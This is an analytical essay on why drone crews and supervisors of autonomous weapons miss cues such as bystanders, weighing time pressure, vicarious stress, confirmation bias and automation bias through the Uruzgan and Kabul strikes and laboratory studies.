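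It probably also matters which cues people expect to answer for. In the 1952 tracking experiment that Leibowitz cited, incentives for tracking made people worse at detecting peripheral stimuli. A squadron that debriefed its sensor operators only on how steadily they had held the laser would create a similar incentive. If it also asked who had entered the picture during the last minute, looking for bystanders would become part of the main task. Attention is limited, though, and holding crews answerable for every cue on ten channels would give them no priorities.

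## Whether time pressure and danger to friendly forces cause cues to be missed

A crew that attacks to save troops usually also has to hurry, but psychologists have mostly studied time pressure and fear for others separately. Military investigators examined two American strikes that involved both and killed civilians, one in the Afghan province of Uruzgan in 2010 and the other in Kabul in 2021.

### What people do when time is short

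In *The Harassed Decision Maker*, Wright (1974) asked students to judge cars described by several attributes, and varied the time they had and the level of distraction. Under heavy time pressure, the students relied on fewer attributes and gave more weight to unfavourable ones. Wright inferred this from their judgments, so he couldn't tell whether a student had skipped an attribute or had read it and ignored it.

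In 1988, Payne, Bettman and Johnson avoided this problem by hiding information about gambles in boxes on a computer screen. People had to open the boxes one at a time, which showed exactly what they had looked at. With 25 seconds to choose a gamble, people worked faster and became somewhat more selective. With only 15 seconds, they also switched from studying each gamble in full to comparing all the gambles on one feature.

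Such a change can be sensible. Suppose someone has eight seconds to choose among four options, each described by four facts that take a second each to read. They can read everything about two options, or the two most important facts about all four. The second plan often leads to a better choice. In computer simulations, Payne and colleagues found that several shortcuts were clearly more accurate under time limits than the procedure that weighs everything.

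Filtering, in which a hurried person keeps the important information and drops the rest, closely resembles attentional narrowing but doesn't require a threat. A crew with two minutes to check ten sources, at 20 seconds each, can check only six, however calm it is. If it skips the list of protected buildings, the cause is poor prioritization rather than poor perception or stress.

Researchers could distinguish filtering from the effect of fear by extending the deadline without making the situation safer. A person who was filtering should go back to the neglected sources, while a frightened person might keep missing things for as long as the fear lasted. Asking people what they had left out would also help, because someone who decides to skip the map knows they skipped it.

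The experiments with boxes help explain why a hurried operator doesn't call up a second camera or ask an analyst for an opinion. They are less useful for explaining why an operator misses a person who walks into a picture the operator is already watching, because seeing that person doesn't require a separate action like opening a box.

Feeling hurried may be enough to cause some of these effects. In a pilot study and two experiments with 162 university students, those who felt pressed for time considered fewer alternatives and consequences, even when they had enough time. A crew may also have no fixed deadline but know that every minute of delay leaves troops in danger. *When time is money* reports two experiments on this kind of pressure, in which people lose something by waiting. People generally adapted well, but under this pressure their expected payoff was lower when they aimed for accuracy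 than when they aimed to save effort. Telling a crew to be certain may therefore not help much unless someone also tells them how long it is worth waiting to be certain.

### Fear on someone else's behalf

Most research on vicarious stress uses the Trier Social Stress Test, in which a person gives a speech and does mental arithmetic in front of unfriendly judges. In *Cortisol Increase in Empathic Stress Is Modulated by Emotional Closeness and Observation Modality*, Engert and colleagues (2014) measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in people watching someone else take the test. About 26 per cent of the watchers had a rise large enough to count as a stress response. The figure was 40 per cent for those watching their romantic partner and 10 per cent for those watching a stranger.

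The response occurred in 30 per cent of observers who watched through a one-way mirror and 24 per cent of those who watched by video, so a screen did not prevent it. This supports the idea that a crew in Nevada can become stressed by danger to troops in Afghanistan. But nine in ten people who watched a stranger showed no such response, and it isn't clear whether troops whom a crew knows only by voice are more like strangers or partners. The troops are also in much more danger than someone giving a speech.

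A later study of couples, *Securely stressed*, also found that observers' cortisol changed along with their stressed partners'. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* describes an experiment in which the observers were the experimenters who sat through the speeches, and their cortisol response was proportional to the speaker's. However, sitting on the judging panel may itself be stressful, as *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* points out. Engert's observers only watched, so their results are easier to interpret.

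An observer's stress may not come from concern for the person in trouble. In *Hedione Reduces Subjective Vicarious Stress*, which tested whether a fragrance could reduce this stress, observers who felt more stressed also reported more personal distress ($r = 0.39$), but not more concern for the speaker. Neither distress nor concern was related to the observers' cortisol. If crews are similar, two operators could care equally deeply about a patrol, yet one could stay fairly calm while the other was badly shaken.

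None of these experiments tested what the observers noticed. Cortisol rises over many minutes, so it is a poor measure of someone's state in the thirty seconds before an attack. The shock experiment in *Threat-induced prosocial behavior* had no secondary task that people could neglect. The claim that danger to others causes people to miss cues therefore still depends on the assumption that vicarious stress works like fear for oneself.

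Vicarious stress could also cause mistakes without affecting what people see. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* argues that catching another person's stress can lead observers to help, at least when they see a clear and effective way to do so. Firing may be the obvious way to help for a crew with a missile. Such a crew might notice a child and then look for reasons to doubt what it had seen.

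The right question about each strike is therefore whether anybody noticed the cue. It is cue loss if nobody noticed an available cue, and confirmation bias if someone noticed it but argued it away or took it as support for an existing belief.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

American special forces and Afghan troops were operating in the village of Khod when three vehicles appeared on a mountain road before dawn. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, a reconstruction of the strike on the vehicles, lists the people inside, all civilians, as men hoping to find work in Iran, students, shopkeepers and families visiting relatives. But intercepted communications described insurgents massing to attack the force in the village.

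Helicopters later attacked the convoy, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The Predator crew didn't fire in that attack, but its reports helped convince the ground commander that the vehicles were a threat.

The surveillance lasted more than four hours, according to *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011), which published the military's record of the conversations. Those watching included a Predator crew in Nevada, analysts in Florida who screened its video, and the crew of an AC-130 gunship overhead.

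The transcript shows that the Predator crew heard the reports of children and questioned them. When the intelligence coordinator passed on a screener's report of at least one child near a vehicle, the sensor operator swore, asked where, and doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to call something a child than a rifle. The crew later told the controller with the ground force that there were two possible children, but described them as adolescents or teenagers rather than toddlers. The controller replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

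The crew had heard the cue, asked for evidence and discussed it, so they didn't miss it. The warning became weaker each time someone passed it on, until, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the ground commander believed that the vehicles contained only armed insurgents. He couldn't weigh the warning properly if he never received it in its original form.

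Everyone could see people from the convoy get out and pray, but the crew misinterpreted this too. They took it as a sign that the people were fighters, although praying at dawn is ordinary behaviour for Afghan civilians.

The drone crew's failure to notice women in the convoy, a finding of the Army's investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, is a better candidate for a missed cue. The helicopter crews stopped firing after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. But infrared cameras, which crews rely on in the dark, don't show colour, and the women may have spent most of the journey inside the vehicles.

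The crew's count, which came from the screeners, also included no women. The screeners had no aircraft to fly and no target to track, so if they missed the women too, the women were probably hard to see or out of view. The screeners did report children, but the crew doubted the reports, although both groups were watching the same video in equal safety. A difference in personal danger can't explain this disagreement, but differences in workload, and in how closely each group was involved with the ground team, might.

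The fear for the troops seems to have been real. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reports that the AC-130 ran low on fuel and left at 5:34 a.m. Its commander told McHale, "We knew that as soon as we left they would be in greater danger". The Predator pilot then told his crew, "so it's us". Campo's interviewees most often described an emotional reaction in a situation much like this one. The AC-130's departure also left one crew responsible for the troops, which could make a false alarm seem much less serious than a missed attack.

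The time pressure is harder to judge. The ground commander thought the vehicles were still too far away and decided to wait and "let things unfold", even though the gunship was about to leave. The Predator crew had been tracking the convoy for about three and a half hours by the time of the attack. That was ample time to examine a report of a child, including by asking for still pictures and checking them again, though perhaps not to notice every woman who stepped out briefly.

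McHale called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and wrote that it had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. "Downplayed" fits the transcript well. "Ignored" could mean that the crew never took in the information or that it chose to disregard it, and that distinction matters here. McHale also blamed poorly functioning command posts, which had failed to give the commander evidence that the vehicles weren't hostile. The U.S. Air Force's *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident* (2010) also cites differences in experience as a problem.

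These findings are mostly about communication and judgement, and none establishes that stress reduced what the crew could see. The reluctance to believe that civilians were present also continued after the shooting, when the convoy could not threaten anyone. McHale criticised commanders for failing to report "ample evidence" of civilian casualties for nearly 12 hours while they sought confirmation. Commanders may have had other motives for the delay, such as fear of blame, but their behaviour shows that people can discount evidence of civilians even when there is no attack to prevent.

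### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The threat in Kabul was more immediate. On 26 August a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport during the U.S. evacuation. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of U.S. Central Command (2021), told reporters that his forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike. A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly in that intelligence.

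That morning a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the Americans associated with the Islamic State's Afghan branch. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Up to six MQ-9 Reapers had been watching the compound, and the Americans followed the car for eight hours. It parked in another compound at 4:51 p.m., and two minutes later a Hellfire missile hit it, killing Ahmadi, two other men and seven children.

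The people directing the surveillance were not exposed to the danger at the airport. According to Janes, the strike cell, the team that selected the target, was in Qatar. But the general who approved the launch, Chris Donahue, commanded the ground force at the airport, so he was close to the expected attack. The strike is therefore only partly a case of decisions made by people who were safe.

The cell noticed most of the cues that should have raised doubts about Ahmadi but misread them as confirmation that he was a threat. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike that killed 10* reports that officials watched him load water cans into the car and concluded that he was handling explosives. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they were also suspicious when a computer bag changed hands, because the airport bomber had used one.

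Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found that a child in the compound was visible in the video two minutes before the launch. He said the people watching "100% did not pick up on the child", so in this case, by his account, nobody saw the child and argued that it was an adult or a goat. After reports of civilian casualties, the cell reviewed its footage and found a few partly hidden forms moving in the compound, which it had not reported at the time.

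This makes the child the best candidate for a missed cue in either strike, but it is unclear how easy the child was to see. KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* says the evidence was "not visible" to the cell, which could mean that nobody noticed it or that nobody could have. According to Said, a viewer would have to be looking for the child. The reviewers were looking, because they already knew that children had died, and they could replay the video, while the cell saw it once.

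Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* calls Said's interpretation remarkably generous. It cites his statement that four adults and two children were visible nine seconds before the launch, and asks why the cell had no trained person looking specifically for children. That is a good objection, and it suggests a cause other than fear. If nobody is assigned to search the compound, everyone may watch the car, even without time pressure or danger.

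Confirmation bias could also be part of the reason the child was missed. People who are sure that a car contains a bomb may expect to find the driver's accomplices around it and have little reason to look for a family. Their belief would then affect where they look, before they have seen any cue that they could explain away. Reducing the crew's fear wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the cause would be a belief.

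Some information reached the cell too late or not at all, so failing to act on it was not cue loss on the cell's part. In *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand of CNN report that the CIA warned of civilians just after the launch. A crew can steer a laser-guided missile away from its target, but seconds leave almost no time to receive a message, understand it and act. According to *Just Security*, the intelligence existed before the strike but poor communication delayed it. The cell also apparently didn't know that one building Ahmadi visited was his employer's office.

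McKenzie said that the attack "was not a rushed strike", but also that his forces had acted under "extreme time pressure", and both can be true. The Americans followed the car for eight hours, which was long enough to question whether the driver was a terrorist, although Said thought it too short for the usual careful analysis. But the car stood in the final compound for only two minutes before the missile hit it, so any search there for bystanders had to happen almost at once.

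The cell also had reason to hurry because the compound was about three kilometres from the airport, or three minutes by car at 60 kilometres an hour. McKenzie said the cell struck at that moment because the car was stationary and to reduce the risk to civilians. But striking before the car was back on the road left the cell very little time to look for bystanders in the yard.

Workload is another possible cause. Said described a cell following several threats and vehicles at once, and the teams operating the aircraft could give it more context only through a secure chat. Under those conditions, people might miss a small figure even if the airport had never been attacked.

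Said did think stress played a part, saying that the earlier attack had put the operators on high alert and contributed to confirmation bias (Stars and Stripes, 2021). This is the clearest official statement linking danger to friendly forces with a mistake by a team at a safe distance. But he was explaining why they misread the intelligence, not why they missed the child. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributes the mistake to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and does not mention narrowed attention. It recommends a review of how crews check for civilians.

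The table classifies the main cues from both strikes.

| Strike and cue | Did the people directing the attack or reporting on it notice the cue? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan: possible children | Yes, but the crew doubted the report and called them adolescents | Confirmation bias |
| Uruzgan: prayer | Yes, but the crew took it as a sign of fighters | Confirmation bias |
| Uruzgan: women in the convoy | No | Cue loss only if they were visible before the attack |
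| Kabul: water cans and computer bag | Yes, but the cell took them as signs of a bomb plot | Confirmation bias |
| Kabul: child in the compound | No | Probably cue loss, although the child was hard to see |
| Kabul: CIA warning | It came after the launch | Neither, because it arrived too late |

### Why these strikes cannot settle the cause

The failure to notice the child in Kabul may be a clear case of cue loss, but it counts as attentional narrowing only if a calm team with the same video and workload would have been more likely to notice the child. Researchers could test this by showing the footage in calm conditions to operators who didn't know the outcome and had the same other jobs to do. If only one in ten noticed the child, stress would be a poor explanation for the cell's failure. If nine in ten did, stress would be a more plausible explanation, but poor instructions or the belief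 that the car held a bomb could also account for the failure.

The larger problem is that both strikes are famous because they went wrong. Imagine 1,000 attacks, with crews under stress in 900 and calm in 100. If crews miss a vital cue in 1 per cent of attacks whether they are stressed or not, nine of the ten failures will involve stressed crews. An investigator who studied only the failures would find stress in nearly all of them, even though it had made no difference to the failure rate.

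If stress tripled the rate, stressed crews would miss a vital cue in 3 per cent of attacks, and there would be 27 failures among stressed crews and one among calm crews. Two failures picked at random would both involve stress about 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent if stress had no effect. Finding stress in both Uruzgan and Kabul is therefore almost as likely if stress has no effect as if it triples the rate of missed cues. These numbers are invented, but similar ones are plausible, since nearly all of Campo's interviewees remembered being nervous at their first strike.

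A few days before the Kabul strike, during the same period of alarm, the Americans carried out a strike in Nangarhar province that McKenzie called very successful. One apparent success doesn't show that stress is harmless, and nobody has published a search of that video for missed bystanders. If a crew overlooks someone who then walks away unhurt, no investigator will hear about it.

The accounts of the failures are biased. Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved, but after a disaster people have reasons to emphasise how serious the threat seemed. The military also has an interest in describing it as an honest mistake under pressure. Said may well be right about the stress, but the people he interviewed couldn't know what they would have noticed on a calmer day. Outsiders can't fully check his reasoning because his report is classified, as is the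 Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's later *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022).

A better study would start with a random sample of attacks, including successful ones and those that crews called off. It would need a blind review of the recordings and separate ratings of the danger to friendly troops, the deadline and the number of messages. Researchers would have difficulty finding attacks in which friendly troops were in serious danger but the crew had plenty of time, and hurried attacks in which no troops were in danger.

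## How the question changes for supervisors of autonomous weapons

In Uruzgan and Kabul, people kept cameras on the vehicles for hours before anyone fired. An autonomous weapon can find a target, follow it and guide itself in, leaving a supervisor to approve or stop the attack. A supervisor who doesn't have to hold crosshairs steady should have more attention to spare for bystanders, such as a child in the next yard. But they may also be watching several attacks at once, in places they have never seen, after an hour with nothing to do.

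### Approving an attack and stopping one

Some autonomous weapons attack only with a supervisor's approval, while others attack unless the supervisor intervenes. If a drowsy supervisor doesn't look at the screen for two minutes, a weapon that needs approval will do nothing and the target may escape, but one that attacks by default will continue and may kill bystanders. Haste is dangerous with both kinds, because a supervisor who looks only at the target can approve an attack, or let one continue, without noticing who else is there.

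A sensor operator's central cue is usually the point where the laser has to land, while a supervisor's is more likely to be whatever the machine highlights, such as a truck with a coloured box round it. The best reason to call off the attack may be somewhere else, perhaps a bus turning into the street or a clinic marked on the map. Mather and colleagues argue that arousal strengthens attention to whatever stands out or serves the current goal. If they are right, stress should make it even harder for a supervisor to look away from a brightly marked target, because it both stands out and serves the goal.

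A supervisor who watches several attacks can miss things even without stress. If the supervisor checks four attacks in turn for 30 seconds each, a full round takes 120 seconds. When a bystander takes 20 seconds to cross one of the pictures, the chance that the supervisor sees any of the crossing is at most $(30 + 20)/120$, or about 42 per cent. The supervisor would miss the other 58 per cent of such crossings, with or without fear, because they were looking at the other attacks.

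The machine may also leave information out. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) describes systems that filter out the alternatives and show a commander a single "best" target, which the commander can only approve. Training people to be more sceptical wouldn't solve this, because they would have nothing to compare the target with. The commentary instead recommends requiring systems to show competing hypotheses, other targets or their own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. A supervisor who is never shown an alternative hasn't overlooked it, just as the Kabul cell didn't overlook the CIA warning that arrived after the launch.

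Time pressure remains, and automation may increase it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people using the Maven Smart System, which helps the US military find targets, performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 support staff. Maven advises people and is not an autonomous weapon, but a supervisor of one could face the same pace. If a hundredth of the staff handle the same number of targets, far fewer people are available to notice something odd about each one.

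A supervisor can also fear for friendly troops or dread an inquiry, although the dread of an inquiry may depend on how the weapon works. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. A supervisor who has to approve each attack may therefore expect more blame for a mistake, and check more carefully, than one whose weapon attacks unless they press a stop button.

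It is harder to say whether supervisors' hearts would race, as nearly all of Campo's interviewees remembered theirs doing. Those crews released and guided the weapon themselves, then watched it hit. Approving an attack may feel just as serious at first, but perhaps less so by the fortieth approval in a shift.

### A robot that turned for home

The closest experiment to supervising an autonomous weapon involved no weapon. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) asked 23 French defence staff to control a real ground robot from a closed room with no view of it. During a mission of about four minutes, the robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a metal target. It then prompted the participant to take over with a joystick and bring it close enough to read a short message on each side of the target.

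While the participant was doing this, an experimenter triggered a low-battery warning and the robot started driving back to its base. The participant could override it by moving the joystick, but it headed for base again whenever they let go. On the screen, the battery icon went from green to orange with a "Low battery" message, the word "Supervised" flashed twice to show that the robot was driving itself, and the mission label changed to "Back to base". The participants had learned what these alerts meant, had practised dealing with each possible failure once, and knew that they should let a robot with a low battery return to base immediately.

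Of the 12 people who received only these alerts, eight kept driving the robot back to the target. The robot's behaviour surprised them, but all eight said afterwards that they had noticed none of the alerts. The other four noticed the failure quickly and let the robot leave.

For the other 11 participants, the computer stopped the robot and blanked the video for one second. It then showed the reason for the robot's behaviour, alone for three seconds and over the restored video for three more. All 11 noticed the failure, and 10 let the robot go. Unlike the eight in the other group who missed the cue altogether, the eleventh noticed it but thought there was enough power left, and carried on for 50 seconds until the experiment ended.

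The groups were small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the blanked video had no effect, all eight people who missed the alerts would have been in the group of 12 in only about one in a thousand experiments.

Dehais and colleagues also recorded eye movements and heart rate. The table gives averages for the period after the battery warning.

| Measure | Alerts only | Video blanked and reason shown |
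|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the video | 91% | 60% |
| Number of screen areas looked at | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Change in how often gaze moved between areas, compared with the period before the warning | −32% | +328% |
| Heart rate above resting level | 11.5 beats per minute | 1.6 beats per minute |

Some of these differences probably resulted from the decision rather than caused it. Someone still trying to read the target has to look at the video, but someone who has sent the robot home has little reason to. The eye movements in the first second are more informative, because nobody in the second group had read the explanation yet. Nine of the 11 looked away from the blank area within that second, five of them to the battery gauge. Removing the video seems to have freed their attention as intended.

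The experiment doesn't show that the computer had to remove the video. The computer also stopped the robot and put an explanation where people were already looking, and either of those might have been enough. The usual alerts were small, silent changes on a crowded screen, so a comparison group with a loud alarm or a large message over the video would have been useful. Dehais and colleagues also warn that hiding information even briefly can be dangerous, and recommend it only as a last resort.

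A weapon could use this method only for problems that its own software had detected. The robot could explain why it was leaving because it had detected that its battery was low. If a weapon's software fails to recognise a small figure as a child, nothing triggers it to blank the video or show an explanation. The method could help a supervisor notice a neglected fault or a message from an analyst, but it wouldn't necessarily help with a bystander whom neither the software nor the analyst had identified.

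### Whether arousal came before the missed alerts

The heart rates don't prove that stress narrowed people's attention, though Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) argue for something close to this in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*. They studied 13 people who received only the usual alerts, which nine missed and four noticed. These were probably the 12 people from the first paper plus one more, since their ages, schooling and eye movements match almost exactly. The study is therefore mostly a closer look at the same people rather than a replication.

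During the failure, heart rate averaged 16.8 beats per minute above resting level in the nine participants who persisted and 3.2 above it in the four who didn't. All four looked at the battery status, but none of the nine did. Dehais and colleagues think that the conflict with the robot acted as a stressor and narrowed attention. They argue that a heavier visual load can't explain the narrower gaze, because the task in the centre of the screen did not become more demanding after the warning.

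But driving a robot that keeps trying to leave is hard work even if the picture is no more complicated. The four who noticed the alerts had stopped doing that work, which could explain why their hearts slowed. On this view, missing the alerts led the others to struggle with the robot, which raised their heart rates.

The order of events also makes it unlikely that the conflict first drew participants' attention to the video. They had been spending more and more of their time on it since the mission began, and they were already absorbed in it when the alerts appeared. The conflict may have kept their attention there for the next 50 seconds.

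The better evidence for arousal comes from before the warning. The four people who later noticed it already had lower heart rates than the others during the search and the identification task, and they had looked at more parts of the screen. Being calmer may have let them look around, or they may have been better at driving the robot, which would have left them both calmer and freer to look. Four people are too few to separate these explanations, and the researchers ran no statistical tests on this group.

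A follow-up could test whether participants miss alerts because they are concerned about the mission or because they are absorbed in the task. Every participant would face the same robot, which would resist them. Some would be told that a colleague's safety depended on the mission, while for the others little would depend on it. If the first group missed more alerts, concern would be a plausible cause. If both groups missed the same number, absorption would be the more likely cause.

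Whatever the heart rates mean, eight of 12 trained people missed alerts that stayed on the screen, in a task where the worst likely outcome was a robot stranded outdoors. A weapon supervisor who missed a similar warning during an attack might be frightened, but could have missed it without being afraid.

Regis, Dehais and colleagues (2012), in *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling*, reanalysed the eye recordings for signs of tunnelling that don't depend on a particular screen layout. A computer could use such signs, if they were reliable, to decide when to interrupt someone. After the battery warning, people who received only the usual alerts moved their eyes more slowly on average than the other group. The groups also differed in how much time they spent on short fixations, but not reliably in the share of time they spent on rapid eye movements.

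These measures may not be detecting tunnelling itself. Regis and colleagues compared people by which screen they saw, although a few who saw the usual screen noticed the alerts. The other screen had just removed what everyone was looking at, which would make almost anyone's eyes move. A fairer test would compare people who missed the alerts with people who noticed them on the same screen. Even then, a supervisor whose gaze moves slowly could be either stuck on the target or checking it carefully.

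### An hour with nothing to do

A supervisor may also fail because their attention drifts from the task. In one deliberately undemanding two-hour simulation, 131 American psychology students supervised four aircraft. Their most relevant job was to check targets that software had selected in still pictures. Red boxes marked the tanks the software classified as enemies, but friendly tanks looked only slightly different. Students had 20 seconds to authorise or refuse each strike. The software was right 60 per cent of the time for some students and about 87 per cent for the others.

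With the less reliable software, accuracy on this task held up for the first 45 minutes, fell during the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when students could see on the map that the flights were nearly over. At its lowest, accuracy was about two standard deviations below its starting level, a very large drop. With the more reliable software, the later drop was smaller and shorter. Accuracy also fluctuated from one quarter-hour to the next, so harder pictures may account for some of the change.

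The students became much less engaged over the two hours but no more distressed. Narrowing of attention under threat is a difficult explanation to support here, because the students were not especially stressed and their mistakes were in the main task. A vigilance decrement fits better, although in simple laboratory tasks most of the decline in performance usually happens within the first half-hour.

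The students accepted less of the software's advice on the weapon task as time went on, especially when the software was unreliable. The researchers had expected tired people to accept it more often. They suggest that the students stopped judging the advice because it was extra work. After 45 minutes, students also let more pictures expire without opening them. An unopened picture means no attack if the weapon needs approval, but it could mean an unchecked attack if the weapon attacks by default.

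Students who reported more distress at the end tended to be less accurate if they had used the unreliable software, but more accurate if they had used the reliable software. Stress may have harmed the judgement of those using the unreliable software, but repeatedly finding its mistakes and struggling to correct them might well have caused the distress. The students also had secondary jobs, such as clicking on unidentified aircraft that appeared on the map. The published analysis concentrates on the two picture tasks, so it can't show whether distressed students neglected the secondary jobs first.

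In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) describe a four-hour simulation in which people supervised several vehicles that needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They report that participants became less able to keep their attention on the task over the four hours but generally reacted to events faster, so a quick response was not a sign that somebody had been watching closely.

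Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction if they switch their attention efficiently between the task and other things. Switching like this would suit a supervisor who gets a clear signal and several minutes to respond, but it works much less well for one who has ten seconds to stop an attack, since they may spend those seconds working out what is happening.

### Approving targets that a machine has chosen

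Most recent experiments on machine-proposed targets study automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. This bias can lead people to follow bad advice from the machine or fail to act because it gave no alert. Skitka and colleagues found both mistakes in a simulated cockpit, and students who expected to have to justify their performance made fewer of them.

Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from an earlier nine-country survey of the public, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had used to study trust in AI. The cadets were less likely either to trust the algorithm too much or to reject it without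 justification.

Military education may explain the difference, but the study did not randomly assign people to attend West Point. Only 236 of the 529 cadets contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested or conscientious. They earned a few bonus points for a survey that typically took 12 minutes, a very different task from deciding whether to stop a missile. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training caused the result.

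In another experiment, people were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from a computer decision-support system. One of the researchers, who worked with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, described the experiment for the Carnegie Endowment (2026). He argues that writers on war often assert automation bias without evidence. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a project with Shandler and Gross that planned to test military personnel in simulated decisions.

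Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, found the opposite problem, consistent overtrust in AI, in two simulated drone-warfare experiments with 558 people, the Houston Herald reports. To make the decisions feel serious, they first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. If everyone saw the pictures, the results can't show whether raising the stakes this way made people trust the AI more or notice less.

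These results may not conflict. People might prefer a human source when deciding whether to approve a strike, yet still change their own answer when a machine contradicts them. But neither kind of result shows what people saw. Suppose two supervisors each review 100 proposed attacks, and 20 of the pictures have a bystander in one corner. One supervisor distrusts the software and rejects 30 attacks at random, which would include about six of the 20 that endanger a bystander. The other notices the bystander in 18 of the pictures and rejects only those attacks. The first supervisor looks more careful because they approve fewer attacks, even though the second stops more of the attacks that endanger a bystander.

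A US Army simulation had several of the features needed to study this question. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, had 28 cadets work in pairs from a simulated command vehicle. One drove an armed robot while the other operated its weapon, with a retired master gunner as their commander. Targets stayed exposed for 100 seconds in one condition and 50 in the other, and wristbands recorded the cadets' heart rate and skin conductance.

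Schaefer and colleagues wanted to measure trust within a team, so they looked at gunnery scores, facial expressions and the time it took to fire and hit, among other things. A pair that hit the target sooner might have done so by ignoring the rest of the range. With a few additions, such as a friendly truck that sometimes appeared behind the target, a similar simulation could show whether cadets with less time or higher arousal hit the target just as often but overlooked the truck. To show that threat was responsible, it would still need to vary danger or blame separately from time.

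### Why the Patriot incidents are only a contrast

The best-known mistakes by people supervising an automated weapon happened in Iraq in 2003, when crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that the systems had identified both aircraft as enemy missiles and three airmen died. In a third incident, an American jet fired on a Patriot radar unit.

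These crews were working within range of attack. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the soldiers who fired on 22 March thought they were shooting at an Iraqi missile designed to destroy air-defence systems like their own. Unlike a supervisor on another continent, they had reason to fear that waiting would kill them. If fear narrowed their attention, the incidents would show only that people in danger can miss things.

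Several other explanations don't involve fear. Major General Michael Vane, then chief of air defense artillery, worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. A lack of vigilance sounds like too little arousal rather than too much. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, emphasised inadequate training. Breaking Defense quotes his warning that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". *Machine Failing* (2024) blames the way contractors and procurement officials developed the software with too little connection to the soldiers who would use it. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes the incidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

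Breaking Defense reports that two of the 11 Patriot launches hit allied aircraft. That is an alarming rate for a weapon with human supervisors, but it doesn't show what the supervisors overlooked. If the system displayed a friendly aircraft as a missile and nothing else on the screen contradicted it, a calm, fully attentive crew could have made the same mistake.

### Which findings carry over to supervisors

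The research on time pressure probably applies best to supervisors of autonomous weapons. People who are short of time filter out some information whether or not they control the weapon directly, and a supervisor following four attacks has more to check than a crew following one. If the software's recommendation always comes first, the supervisor may never get to the map of protected buildings.

Research on boredom may apply even more strongly to supervisors than to Reaper crews, because supervisors have less to do between attacks, while Reaper sensor operators have to keep moving the camera. Inattention is most dangerous with weapons that attack unless stopped, because the attack goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing.

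Attentional tunnelling could affect supervisors too, depending on what they are doing. The French participants were steering when they missed the alerts, so their task at that moment was closer to a sensor operator's than a supervisor's. A supervisor who only approves targets has no such struggle to become absorbed in. But one who tries to override a weapon without understanding what it is doing could end up in nearly the same position, just when an explanation matters most.

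Threat probably narrows a supervisor's attention more when their workload is heavier. If fear works like the heat in Bursill's experiment, a supervisor who is anxious about a patrol could miss far more while overseeing six attacks than while checking one stationary target. Taking manual work away from supervisors would then protect their attention only if commanders didn't fill the spare time with more targets.

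The dollar-sign experiments on self-evaluation threat may be slightly closer to some supervisors' work than to a Reaper crew's. A supervisor who has a few seconds with each still picture depends more on a quick look than a crew that has watched a house all day. But the students in the experiments had far less than a few seconds, and they weren't judging a machine's answer.

Findings about confirmation bias also seem relevant, though the supervisor's belief would come from software. The Kabul cell built its own case against the white Corolla over several hours, whereas a supervisor might accept a label produced in less than a second. A supervisor who sees a small figure beside the truck and decides that the machine must have checked for children has noticed the cue and explained it away.

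The evidence on arousal applies less well to supervisors, because Campo's interviews, Lee's observations and the Italian saliva samples all come from people who were flying aircraft or guiding weapons. A supervisor who hears a frightened controller on the radio may react much as those crews did. But a supervisor who receives only a map symbol and a request for approval may feel very little, and may also lack the controller's account of what is happening on the ground.

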